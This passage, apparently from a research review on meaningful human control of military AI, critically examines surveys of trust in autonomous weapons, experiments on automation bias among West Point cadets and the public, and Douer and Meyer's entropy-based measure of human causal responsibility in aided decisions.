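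In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the others. They gave the lowest rating to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People were less resistant to using AI to identify potential targets for air strikes, as many decision support systems do.

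Both surveys found that people react badly to the combination of lethal force and full autonomy. Their figures are not comparable, because one measured whether people found a use appropriate and the other measured whether they trusted a system. Jungherr and colleagues also gave everyone the same six descriptions, which differ in task as well as in lethality and autonomy. One system analyses satellite images, for example, while another jams enemy communications. This makes the effect of autonomy harder to isolate than in Lushenko's profiles. In both surveys, the researchers described human control to respondents but did not observe it.

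Among civilians in the public survey, the strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society in general, for instance by helping the economy grow. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 of a point more support. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined, though it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous lethal system. These are correlations, so they don't establish what causes support.

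If officers resemble the public in this respect, their general level of trust may shift with their experience of AI outside the armed forces. Random assignment keeps such influences from biasing Lushenko's comparison between shared control and full autonomy, because the same officers rated both, but the average scores could still change. An officer who has found a chatbot useful at home since October 2023 might now rate every profile a point higher without having gained any more control over a weapon.

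## The aircraft identification experiment: measuring what users do with advice

The officers at the war colleges rated systems they never used. Kahn and colleagues instead gave people advice and recorded whether they followed it, which measures reliance rather than trust. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

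### One trial

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds that gave immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each answer, and part of the aircraft was obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden.

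Suppose a cadet answers "friendly". The cadet then reads a message saying that an AI algorithm, which has undergone extensive testing and training, has identified the aircraft as an enemy. The message also includes a reminder of the cadet's first answer. The cadet then gives a final answer, either keeping "friendly" or changing to "enemy".

The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong. Together, these variations made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

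A computer assigned the conditions at random, so the advice was right about half the time, even when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Anyone who followed the advice blindly would have done no better than chance.

### Counting the errors

Kahn and colleagues limited their main analysis to AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They defined following advice as switching to match it. When the AI contradicts a participant's first answer, there are four possible outcomes.

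| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Algorithm aversion |

The first row matches a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, takes from an earlier review. It counts only cases in which wrong advice leads someone to change a correct first answer, which separates automation bias from errors the person would have made anyway.

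Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals seem too high for that. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, making 1,180 trials, and the AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. Advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts about half of all first answers, however accurate those answers are, so only about 260 trials should have qualified, but the analysis includes 516. The public's total is also about twice the expected number.

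The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the participant agreed, and the coding rule would misclassify them. If a cadet correctly answers "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it, the cadet has not switched, so the trial would count as rejecting correct advice. If the cadet and the AI both wrongly answer "enemy", keeping that answer would count as correctly rejecting wrong advice.

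### What the cadets and the public did

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind, all rounds | 14% | 23% |
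| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trust index (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The second and third rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The cadets' 20 errors are 3.9 per cent of all 516 trials, but only about half of those trials, roughly 258, had wrong advice to follow. As a share of those, the errors come to about 8 per cent. The predicted rates are close to what this simple calculation gives, although they come from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age and sex. The predicted rates are the better guide to what happens when a system makes a mistake.

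Even these rates probably understate how often people gave in, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice could contradict people only when their first answer was right. If participants were right as often in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave in to roughly 10 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and the public to about 35 per cent. The estimates are rough because the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not.

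The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. They appear to show that both groups rejected nearly 90 per cent of the correct advice they received. But if the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, then in about 200 of the 258 or so trials with correct advice, the AI's advice matched their first answer. At most about 60 of the 229 "rejections" could then have been real. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them readier to accept correct advice. The counts don't support either conclusion unless the trials with matching advice are excluded.

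The article also gives two sets of figures for the overall rate of switching. Its tables give 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public, while its text gives 0.065 and 0.116, about half as much, and does not explain the difference. The table figures are probably the plain frequencies, since Horowitz and Kahn also report 0.23 for their full sample. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public.

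### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets better calibrated. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their first answer to the AI's, unlike someone who has clearly seen the aircraft's tail. In the larger survey, people who got every practice round right switched answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

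The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly, because half of all people who guess every time will get at least three right. The adjustment can therefore remove only part of the difference in skill.

The evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets from wrong advice is weak. Cadets scored 0.41 on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, against 0.25 for the public, but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice in the combined sample. That might be because the relationship is curved, which a linear model like the West Point one can miss. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with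 the most.

The groups differ in other ways too. The public sample came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of it was female, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets. It dates from 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knew little about AI in 2025. The first point is true of the task itself, but reliance also depends on what people expect of an AI adviser, and three years of using chatbots could have raised or lowered those expectations.

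Effort may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the clearest evidence of automation bias came from participants with no stake in the task or from tasks unlike their normal work. Experts doing realistic tasks showed much less bias, or none. Cadets who expect to command soldiers may have tried harder than people filling in an online survey. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could give the same test to cadets in their first and final years, or randomly assign some cadets to a course on automation bias.

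### Similar trust, different reliance

The last row of the table matters most for the choice between measuring trust and measuring control. After the task, both groups responded to seven statements about AI, for example that it is exciting, dangerous or more accurate than humans. Kahn and colleagues combined the answers into a trust index, on which the two groups scored almost the same. Yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the other group. An army with only the trust scores would have expected the two groups to behave alike.

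The small difference in trust is statistically significant in the article, but that calculation counts each person's score ten times, once for each round. If each person's score is counted only once, the difference is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. In the model, a person's attitudes to AI also did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

This is good evidence that a general trust score can't replace a measure of reliance. It is weaker evidence that trust and reliance are unrelated, partly because the index includes items such as whether AI is sinister or exciting, which are quite different from expecting a system to perform reliably. The statement closest to that expectation is that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed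 were ahead by 6.9 points. The cadets were more excited about AI but more doubtful of its accuracy, and the index averages the two. They trusted AI less on the statement that best fits the definition of trust, and they also relied on it less.

The null result for individuals rests on only about 160 errors, so its margin of error is wide. The margins are similar for all the scales in the model, which suggests that the researchers standardised them. If so, a member of the public whose attitudes were one standard deviation more favourable than average might follow wrong advice between 16 and 23 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent on average. The study could not have ruled out the upper figure, which would matter a great deal to a headquarters that handles thousands of recommendations.

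Larger studies have found a link between people's attitudes to AI and how they use its advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that they were told an AI had taken from company reports. The researchers had measured attitudes to AI a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, so the task could not influence the answers. Attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, whatever they thought of AI.

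The 2022 survey is harder to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least trust in AI switched least after its advice, and that describing the AI as well tested mattered more to people with above-average trust. But in their statistical models, which hold background in AI and other factors constant, people with more favourable attitudes switched slightly less, and this association was not always statistically significant. Switching also includes accepting correct advice, so neither result strictly measures automation bias.

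Part of the disagreement may come from asking people about AI in general. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between a general tendency to trust and reliance on AI assistance. In its own experiment, users report after each decision how much they trust the particular assistant, and the paper compares their answers with what they do next. Kahn and colleagues could have done the same by asking cadets, before each piece of advice, how often they expected the adviser to be right.

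### Holbrook's experiments on advice about killing

In an earlier pair of experiments, researchers did ask about the particular adviser, and participants deferred to it far more. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

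A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online participants 67 per cent. In those trials the students' accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent, and the online participants' from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Decisions about whether to fire changed about as often as the identifications did.

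For comparison, the cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers after advice. Since about half of the advice contradicted them, they reversed at most about 28 per cent of contradicted answers, and the matched public at most about 46 per cent. The gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants doesn't show that military training protects people, because the tasks differ too much. Kahn and colleagues' participants had a guide to the aircraft's features, while Holbrook's had to rely on a fading memory. In both of Holbrook's experiments, people who reversed their answer had been less confident in it than people who kept it.

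Following the robot may also not have been a mistake, given what participants knew. The robot warned that it could be wrong, but it also described itself as programmed to process such images. Someone who is about 50 per cent sure of an answer and believes that a partner is usually right has good reason to change it. That belief was mistaken, since the robot's advice was random, but participants had almost no way to correct it because they never learned which answers were right.

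In these experiments, trust did predict reliance. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed. Online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, and those who saw a larger gap in the robot's favor reversed their answers more often. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot as intelligent to justify having followed it.

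### What the aircraft task leaves out

The West Point experiment could detect only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, like that of the *Royal Majesty*'s crew, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes such errors in aviation and monitoring. In targeting, software might fail to mark a clinic next to a depot, and an officer might approve the strike because there was no warning. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. Researchers could test for these errors by telling participants that the AI will flag enemy aircraft, then having it leave some unflagged.

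Wrong answers also had no consequences. In combat, the fear of killing friendly troops might make people check more carefully, or make them more willing to shift some of the blame to a machine. Beck and colleagues paid some participants a bonus for good performance and found no consistent effect, but a small bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a death.

Every trial in the main analysis had a right answer that a careful participant could find. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds because participants could not check the advice without a visible third feature, so rejecting it might have been luck. That was reasonable, but the excluded rounds are more like war, where officers often have to decide on incomplete evidence.

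### Whether good calibration amounts to judgement

The cadets seem to do well on the indicator of judgement suggested earlier, the share of wrong recommendations a person rejects. Their predicted error rate of 8.3 per cent suggests that they resisted about 92 per cent of wrong advice, just above the illustrative pass mark of nine in ten. But the 92 per cent seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI made the same mistake. If both take a friendly aircraft for an enemy, it can be shot down even if the cadet made the mistake before seeing the advice.

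A person can also score well without considering the advice at all. Someone who ignored every recommendation would never follow wrong advice, and the study would code them as rejecting correct advice in about 50 per cent of trials. The cadets' rates were close to these, at 3.9 and 44.4 per cent. Because the advice was right only half the time, ignoring it was a good strategy for anyone who could recognise the aircraft, but it would be a very poor one with a system that is right 96 per cent of the time.

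Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that excludes such a person. It requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Here, researchers would compare how often cadets switched when the AI contradicted them correctly and when it did so incorrectly. A much higher rate when the AI was correct would show that the cadets were weighing the advice.

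As evidence of calibration, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6. The public made almost no distinction. The tested adviser was no more accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were responding only to how it was described, although giving more weight to a tested system is sensible in real life. Someone who accepts advice because a system has passed its tests is relying on the testers' judgement. That may be reasonable for recognising an aircraft, but it does not meet the legal duty, as the ICRC describes it, to assess all the information reasonably available before an attack.

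Judgement also involves weighing one kind of mistake against another. The aircraft task counts mistaking a friend for an enemy and mistaking an enemy for a friend as equally bad. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants who had first identified civilians were less willing to reverse their answer than those who had first identified enemies. This reluctance could be good judgement if killing a civilian is worse than letting an enemy escape, but a score based only on accuracy would count it as a flaw whenever the robot was right.

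People's reasons for a decision can provide some of the evidence that a switching rate lacks. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Several doubted that a computer could understand morality. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die, and none said they had followed it blindly. But they may have adopted the recommendation first and found a reason for it later. Researchers could check by asking for reasons before and after the advice and seeing whether the reasons change to fit the recommendation.

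## A formula for the human share of a decision

Asking people for their reasons before and after they receive advice is slow, and a headquarters may handle hundreds of targets a day. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a measure that can be calculated from a record of what a system advised and what its user then did.

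Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted to quantify causal responsibility, the share of an outcome determined by the human rather than the machine. They distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone. An officer who must approve every strike has a large role but may have almost no effect on which strikes take place. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility, so they offer their score as an estimate of how meaningful a person's involvement is.

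### Entropy and a worked example

The score uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If an operator engages half of all contacts, an observer who has to guess the next decision is in the same position as someone guessing a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the operator engages nine contacts in ten, "engage" is usually the right guess, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the operator engages everything, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is 0. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

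H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let X be the human's choice, to engage or hold fire, and Y the system's classification, "target" or "not a target". H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the human's choice that remains for an observer who already knows the classification. Responsibility is the remaining uncertainty as a share of the original uncertainty:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The score is 0 if the classification completely predicts the human's choice, and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all. The numerator, H(X|Y), is the entropy of the two variables together minus the entropy of the system's classification, or H(X,Y) − H(Y).

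Suppose a system flags half of all contacts as targets, and an operator follows it 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it flags the contact. Out of 100 contacts, the operator engages 45 that the system flagged and 5 that it did not, and holds fire on 5 flagged contacts and 45 unflagged ones. The entropy of these four combinations is 1.469 bits. Subtracting 1 bit for the system's classification leaves 0.469. The operator engages half of the contacts, so H(X) is 1 bit, and dividing 0.469 by H(X) gives a responsibility of 0.47. If the operator follows the system 99 per cent of the time, responsibility falls to 0.08.

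This operator departs from the advice in only one case in ten. The score is 0.47, much higher than 0.1, because an observer cannot tell in advance which cases those will be. It doesn't mean that the human made 47 per cent of the decisions.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, incorrectly print the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). The error makes no difference in the example above, where both entropies are 1. But if an operator engages one contact in ten regardless of what the system shows, the printed formula gives 2.13, which exceeds the intended maximum of 1, while the correct formula gives 1. The paper's predictions match the correct formula, so the error seems to be only in the printing.

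### Coin-flippers, perfect operators and rubber stamps

Extreme cases show what the score measures. In the table, half of all contacts are real targets, and the system correctly classifies 90 per cent of real targets and 90 per cent of other contacts.

| What the operator does | Right decisions | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every contact perfectly without looking at the system | 100% | 0.47 |
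| Always follows the system | 90% | 0 |
| Follows the system, except in a random one case in ten | 82% | 0.47 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Engages everything | 50% | 0/0 (undefined) |
| Does the opposite of what the system advises, except in a random one case in ten | 18% | 0.47 |

Three of these operators score 0.47, although one is always right and another is nearly always wrong. The score depends on how well the system's output predicts the operator's choices, and random departures from that output are as hard to predict as careful corrections. The coin-flipper gets the maximum score even though nothing about the contact affects the decision. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which requires a response to the relevant reasons, the coin-flipper has no control.

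If engineers improve the system until it never makes a mistake, the perfect operator's score falls from 0.47 to 0, the same score that someone who copies the screen gets. Yet the operator does exactly what they did before, and would still catch every error if the system broke down. Two good judges of the same contacts will often agree without consulting each other, but the formula counts all of that agreement as the machine's contribution.

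This is a serious problem for the premise that meaningful control requires causal responsibility. The formula measures the human's unique contribution, meaning whatever the human adds that nobody could have predicted from the machine, so the perfect operator can determine every outcome and still contribute nothing by this measure. The premise is plausible if causal responsibility instead means that the human's decision makes a difference to what happens.

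The formula gives no score for the officer who approves everything, because both entropies are 0. An assessor could set the score to 0 by convention, which would suit the passive officer from the earlier example. But the diligent officer left the same approval log, and so would also score 0.

The formula would also give unusable scores for many targeting logs. If officers see only the contacts that the software nominates, its classification is always "target" and can't help an observer predict their decisions. Anyone who rejects even one nomination then scores 1, including an officer who approves 49 files without reading them and rejects the fiftieth by mistake. To fix this, an assessor would also need cases that the software did not nominate, or a more detailed record of its output, such as a confidence score for each target.

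One remedy is to make the advice random in an exercise, as researchers did in the aircraft identification experiment. Random advice has no connection with the truth, so the operator and the system would not tend to agree just because both are accurate, and a low score is evidence of deference. The perfect operator would score 1 and the operator who copies the screen would score 0. The coin-flipper would still score 1, so testers would also need to record accuracy. Operators might also notice that the advice had become useless and stop following it, and the test would then not show how they treat the real system.

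Douer and Meyer discuss an alternative by Chockler and Halpern, which measures whether an action was decisive. An agent's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the agent's action decisive. If three commanders vote unanimously for a strike and a majority is enough, no single vote is decisive. Each vote would become decisive if one of the others changed, so each commander's responsibility is 1/2. If every strike needs one officer's signature, that officer's responsibility is 1, even if they never read a file. The entropy measure would give the same officer a score of 0 if they signed everything the software flagged and nothing else.

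Both answers make sense because the strike depended on the signature, which in turn depended on the software. Douer and Meyer set the alternative aside because it assesses one known set of actions, while designers need an average over many future cases.

### The weapon system

The full version of the formula counts everything the machine does in acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The outcome is the action that takes place, which may differ from what the human chose, so an operator whose orders the weapon ignores correctly scores 0. But the model assumes no noise inside the combined system, so it attributes to the human anything in the outcome that the machine's data and output don't explain. In a headquarters, that could include the effects of a broken radio link or a superior's veto, which would raise the score without giving the operator any more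 influence.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that detects, classifies and then engages contacts with some human involvement. They used signal detection theory, a standard way to describe how well an observer can tell two kinds of thing apart. Suppose targets tend to be hotter than harmless lookalikes, but the temperatures overlap. An observer's sensitivity is the distance between the two average temperatures, measured in standard deviations. With a cut-off midway between the averages, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 classifies about 69 per cent of contacts correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87 per cent. An observer who considers false attacks especially harmful should set a stricter cut-off.

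In the model, the human operator and the machine observe different properties of each contact, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. A rational operator sets a lower threshold of evidence for engaging a contact if the machine classifies it as a target, and a higher one if it doesn't. The better the machine is at classifying contacts, the further apart these two thresholds should be. In the main example, one contact in five is a target, and the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of error is.

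| Relative sensitivity | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| Human's more than three times the machine's | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6–0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4–0.6 |
| Machine's more than twice the human's | Below 0.2 |
| Machine's more than three times the human's | Close to 0 |

Human responsibility is higher when the human and the machine's designers disagree about how serious each kind of error is. When the machine's sensitivity is three times the human's and both use similar cut-offs, human responsibility is below 0.1. If one cut-off is more than ten times stricter than the other, human responsibility rises to between 0.4 and 0.5. For example, an officer who cares far more about civilian deaths than the designers did has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

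The model gives the same score whether the operator must authorise each engagement ("in the loop") or can only abort engagements that otherwise go ahead ("on the loop"), because a rational operator with unlimited time makes the same choices in both cases. This shows that the label indicates little about the human's contribution, but the result depends on leaving time out of the model. If a missile is eight seconds away and the operator is still deciding, an in-the-loop system holds fire, while an on-the-loop system shoots.

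Douer and Meyer conclude that people may contribute little even when they have major functions, and that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They see a choice between letting systems work without people and limiting automation. If systems instead become more capable while a person stays in the loop, that person could have no real influence and be there only to satisfy a regulation. The operator may then take the blame for harm they had little chance of preventing.

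That warning is convincing, but a higher score isn't necessarily better. In the model, the human's share always falls as the machine becomes more sensitive. If a regulation required a minimum score of 0.4, an army could comply by buying a worse classifier. It could also comply by giving operators an independent source of information, which would be a real improvement. Regulators could not tell from the score which the army had done. Douer and Meyer accept that keeping people involved may mean sacrificing some performance, and leave the choice to regulators and designers.

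Their claim that responsibility approaches 1 as the human's sensitivity becomes much greater than the machine's also needs a restriction. It is true if the machine is nearly useless. But the perfect operator in the earlier table has unlimited sensitivity and scores only 0.47, because the system is right often enough that its output predicts the operator's choices. The proof assumes that if a human doesn't need the machine's advice, the human's choices are statistically independent of it.

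The weapon results also rest on strong assumptions that the operator is perfectly rational, knows the machine's error rates, and sees evidence unrelated to the machine's. Performance must also stay stable, so the formula does not directly apply to an operator who is still learning or tires during a night shift. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times and checking whether the score settles. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), another demonstration of the model, describes the work as a proof of concept and calls for studies of more complex automation.

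### Two laboratory experiments

People are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with what students in Tel Aviv did. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A light beside the rectangle showed a classification system's judgment, red for defective and green for sound. The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether that choice was right.

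The researchers controlled how well the students could tell sound items from defective ones by changing how much the lengths of the two kinds overlapped. Half of the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Each student worked with two systems, one at each sensitivity, and judged 100 items with each. The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice. Four items in ten were defective. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one point for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

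In a second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version of the task with two systems, both with a sensitivity of 2.3. One system used the cut-off that suited the students' payoffs. The other was extremely cautious, flagging 99.6 per cent of defective items but also 65 per cent of sound ones.

The table shows three kinds of responsibility. The theoretical score is what the formula predicts for a perfectly rational person, and the measured score comes from the students' actual choices. The felt score is the students' average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about their own contribution.

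| Experiment | Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Theoretical | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| First | 1 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| First | 2.3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Second | 1 | 2.3, matching cut-off | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Second | 1 | 2.3, very cautious | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

The predictions put the groups in nearly the right order. The correlation between the theoretical and measured averages is 0.98, but a correlation can be that high even when the values are far apart. In both experiments, when students with poor information used an accurate system, their measured share was between three and four times the theoretical one.

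Those students overestimated their own ability. Their average cut-offs imply that they followed the accurate system about 90 per cent of the time, while a rational person would have followed it about 98 per cent of the time. As a result, they were worse at telling sound items from defective ones than the system was alone. If a human share of at least 0.4 had been required, these students would have met the requirement, while a rational person, who would have made fewer mistakes, would have failed it.

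As predicted, students took on a much larger share of the decision with the cautious system, even though it was far better than they were at telling items apart. This was partly justified, because the system's red light was right only about half the time and students had to judge most flagged items for themselves. But they also doubted its green light, which was right 99 per cent of the time. Their average cut-off implies that they rejected roughly one in seven of the items the system had cleared, when a rational person would have rejected almost none. An operator who did the same with a weapon system would attack objects that the software had almost certainly been right to clear, and the operator's measured responsibility would increase.

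The setting was favourable to the model. Students saw a simple shape, practised on 50 items and learned the right answer within moments, so they could estimate how good the system was. Officers at war often lack such feedback. Most participants were engineering undergraduates, and Douer and Meyer call for tests in real settings and with people from other backgrounds.

### Responsibility for one past decision

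All these scores are averages over many cases, but an inquiry usually concerns one event. A single decision provides no frequencies from which to calculate entropy. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore keep the original formula for records of repeated decisions and add two measures for a single case.

The first estimates how much of the relevant information came from the human. An investigator calculates the probability that the contact was a target in three ways, using only the system's classification, only the human's own observation, and both together. The human's share is high if the combined estimate is closer to the one based on the human's observation. To measure closeness, Douer and Meyer use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

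Human share = distance from the system's estimate / (distance from the system's estimate + distance from the human's estimate)

The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the human knew at the time. An investigator assigns a value to each possible result and works out the expected value of each action. The investigator then subtracts the best action's expected value from the chosen action's, and the score is e (about 2.72) raised to the power of that difference. The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

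Douer and Meyer's abstract numerical example can easily be put in military terms. Suppose one contact in five is a target. A system flags a contact, which by itself makes the probability of a target 72 per cent. The operator has a less sensitive instrument, but this time its reading by itself implies a probability of only 1 per cent. Together, the two sources imply 8 per cent. The operator holds fire, and the contact turns out to be a target.

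The operator's reading was so clear that the human's share of the information is 79 per cent, even though the system is generally the better judge. For the second measure, Douer and Meyer give each correct decision a value of 10, a false engagement −10 and a missed target −20. Holding fire then has an expected value of 7.6 and engaging −8.4. Holding fire scores 1 for reasonableness even though it turned out badly, as it would in 8 per cent of such cases, so the measure helps protect against hindsight. Douer and Meyer suggest a similar analysis of the Swiss bank UBS, whose staff failed to act on an internal warning before the bank lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011.

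The information measure describes what an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence, not what the operator actually thought. The reasonableness measure depends on the size of the values as well as their proportions. If an investigator divides every value in the example by ten, the preferences stay the same, but the reasonableness of engaging rises from almost 0 to 0.2. A missed target or a dead civilian has no natural unit of value that would settle which scale to use.

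Both measures are also based only on the information the human had, not on what the human should have looked for. An officer who approves a file unread has only the software's recommendation, so their share of the information is correctly 0. But if the software is right 96 per cent of the time, approving its recommendation may well be the best action on the evidence the officer had, and so score 1 for reasonableness. Checking whether the officer met the legal duty that the ICRC describes, to assess all the information reasonably available, would require a further measure of what the officer did not read.

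### How responsible people feel

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* defines sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Like trust, it is a state of mind, and it can be wrong. But if people could reliably tell how much they contributed to a decision, asking them would be easier than calculating their share.

The Tel Aviv experiments offer some support. Across the six groups, average felt responsibility closely followed measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contributions quite accurately. They also report that the two measures matched exactly in the second experiment once they put them on a common scale. This match adds little because the experiment compared only two systems, and standard ways of rescaling make any two pairs of averages identical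 if both rise together.

The questions also covered only part of what "responsibility" usually means. They asked whether students had used the system's indications, relied on them more than on their own ability, and could have done as well without them. A student could answer these accurately and still feel fully responsible for the result. Another question asked whether a person with this system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, average agreement ranged from 4.3 to 5.9 out of 7 across groups. The group whose theoretical share was only 0.12 averaged 4.3, so students did not think that a person with little influence had little responsibility.

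How much students felt they had contributed depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual contribution. An army could therefore change how responsible its operators feel by praising or criticising the software, even if the operators kept making the same decisions.

Researchers can also measure sense of agency indirectly. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* describes experiments that used such estimates alongside direct ratings of responsibility. Military and civilian participants either chose freely whether to give someone a painful shock or followed an order. Direct and indirect measures reflect different levels of a person's experience of acting, so their results can differ. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual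 agents, new psychology research shows*, reports a study in which they gave opposite results. People who worked beside a virtual agent said they felt less responsible for the outcome, but their brain activity tracked their own actions more closely.

The most relevant evidence from military participants comes only from direct ratings of responsibility. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the hard cases, an attack would eliminate enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. They then saw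 the outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

Average felt responsibility was 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. It was 71 under the 4-second limit and 73 under the 15-second limit, and in the hard cases the shorter limit lowered it from 74 to 70. These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. Even with AI advice and little time, participants felt largely responsible for what they did.

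Salatino and colleagues see the lower ratings as an ethical concern and suggest that time pressure may have increased over-reliance on the AI. Their results do not show over-reliance, because the paper reports how often participants attacked, not how often they followed correct or incorrect advice. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clearly justified cases, 2 per cent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones, and the paper reports no significant effect of AI advice or time pressure on those decisions.

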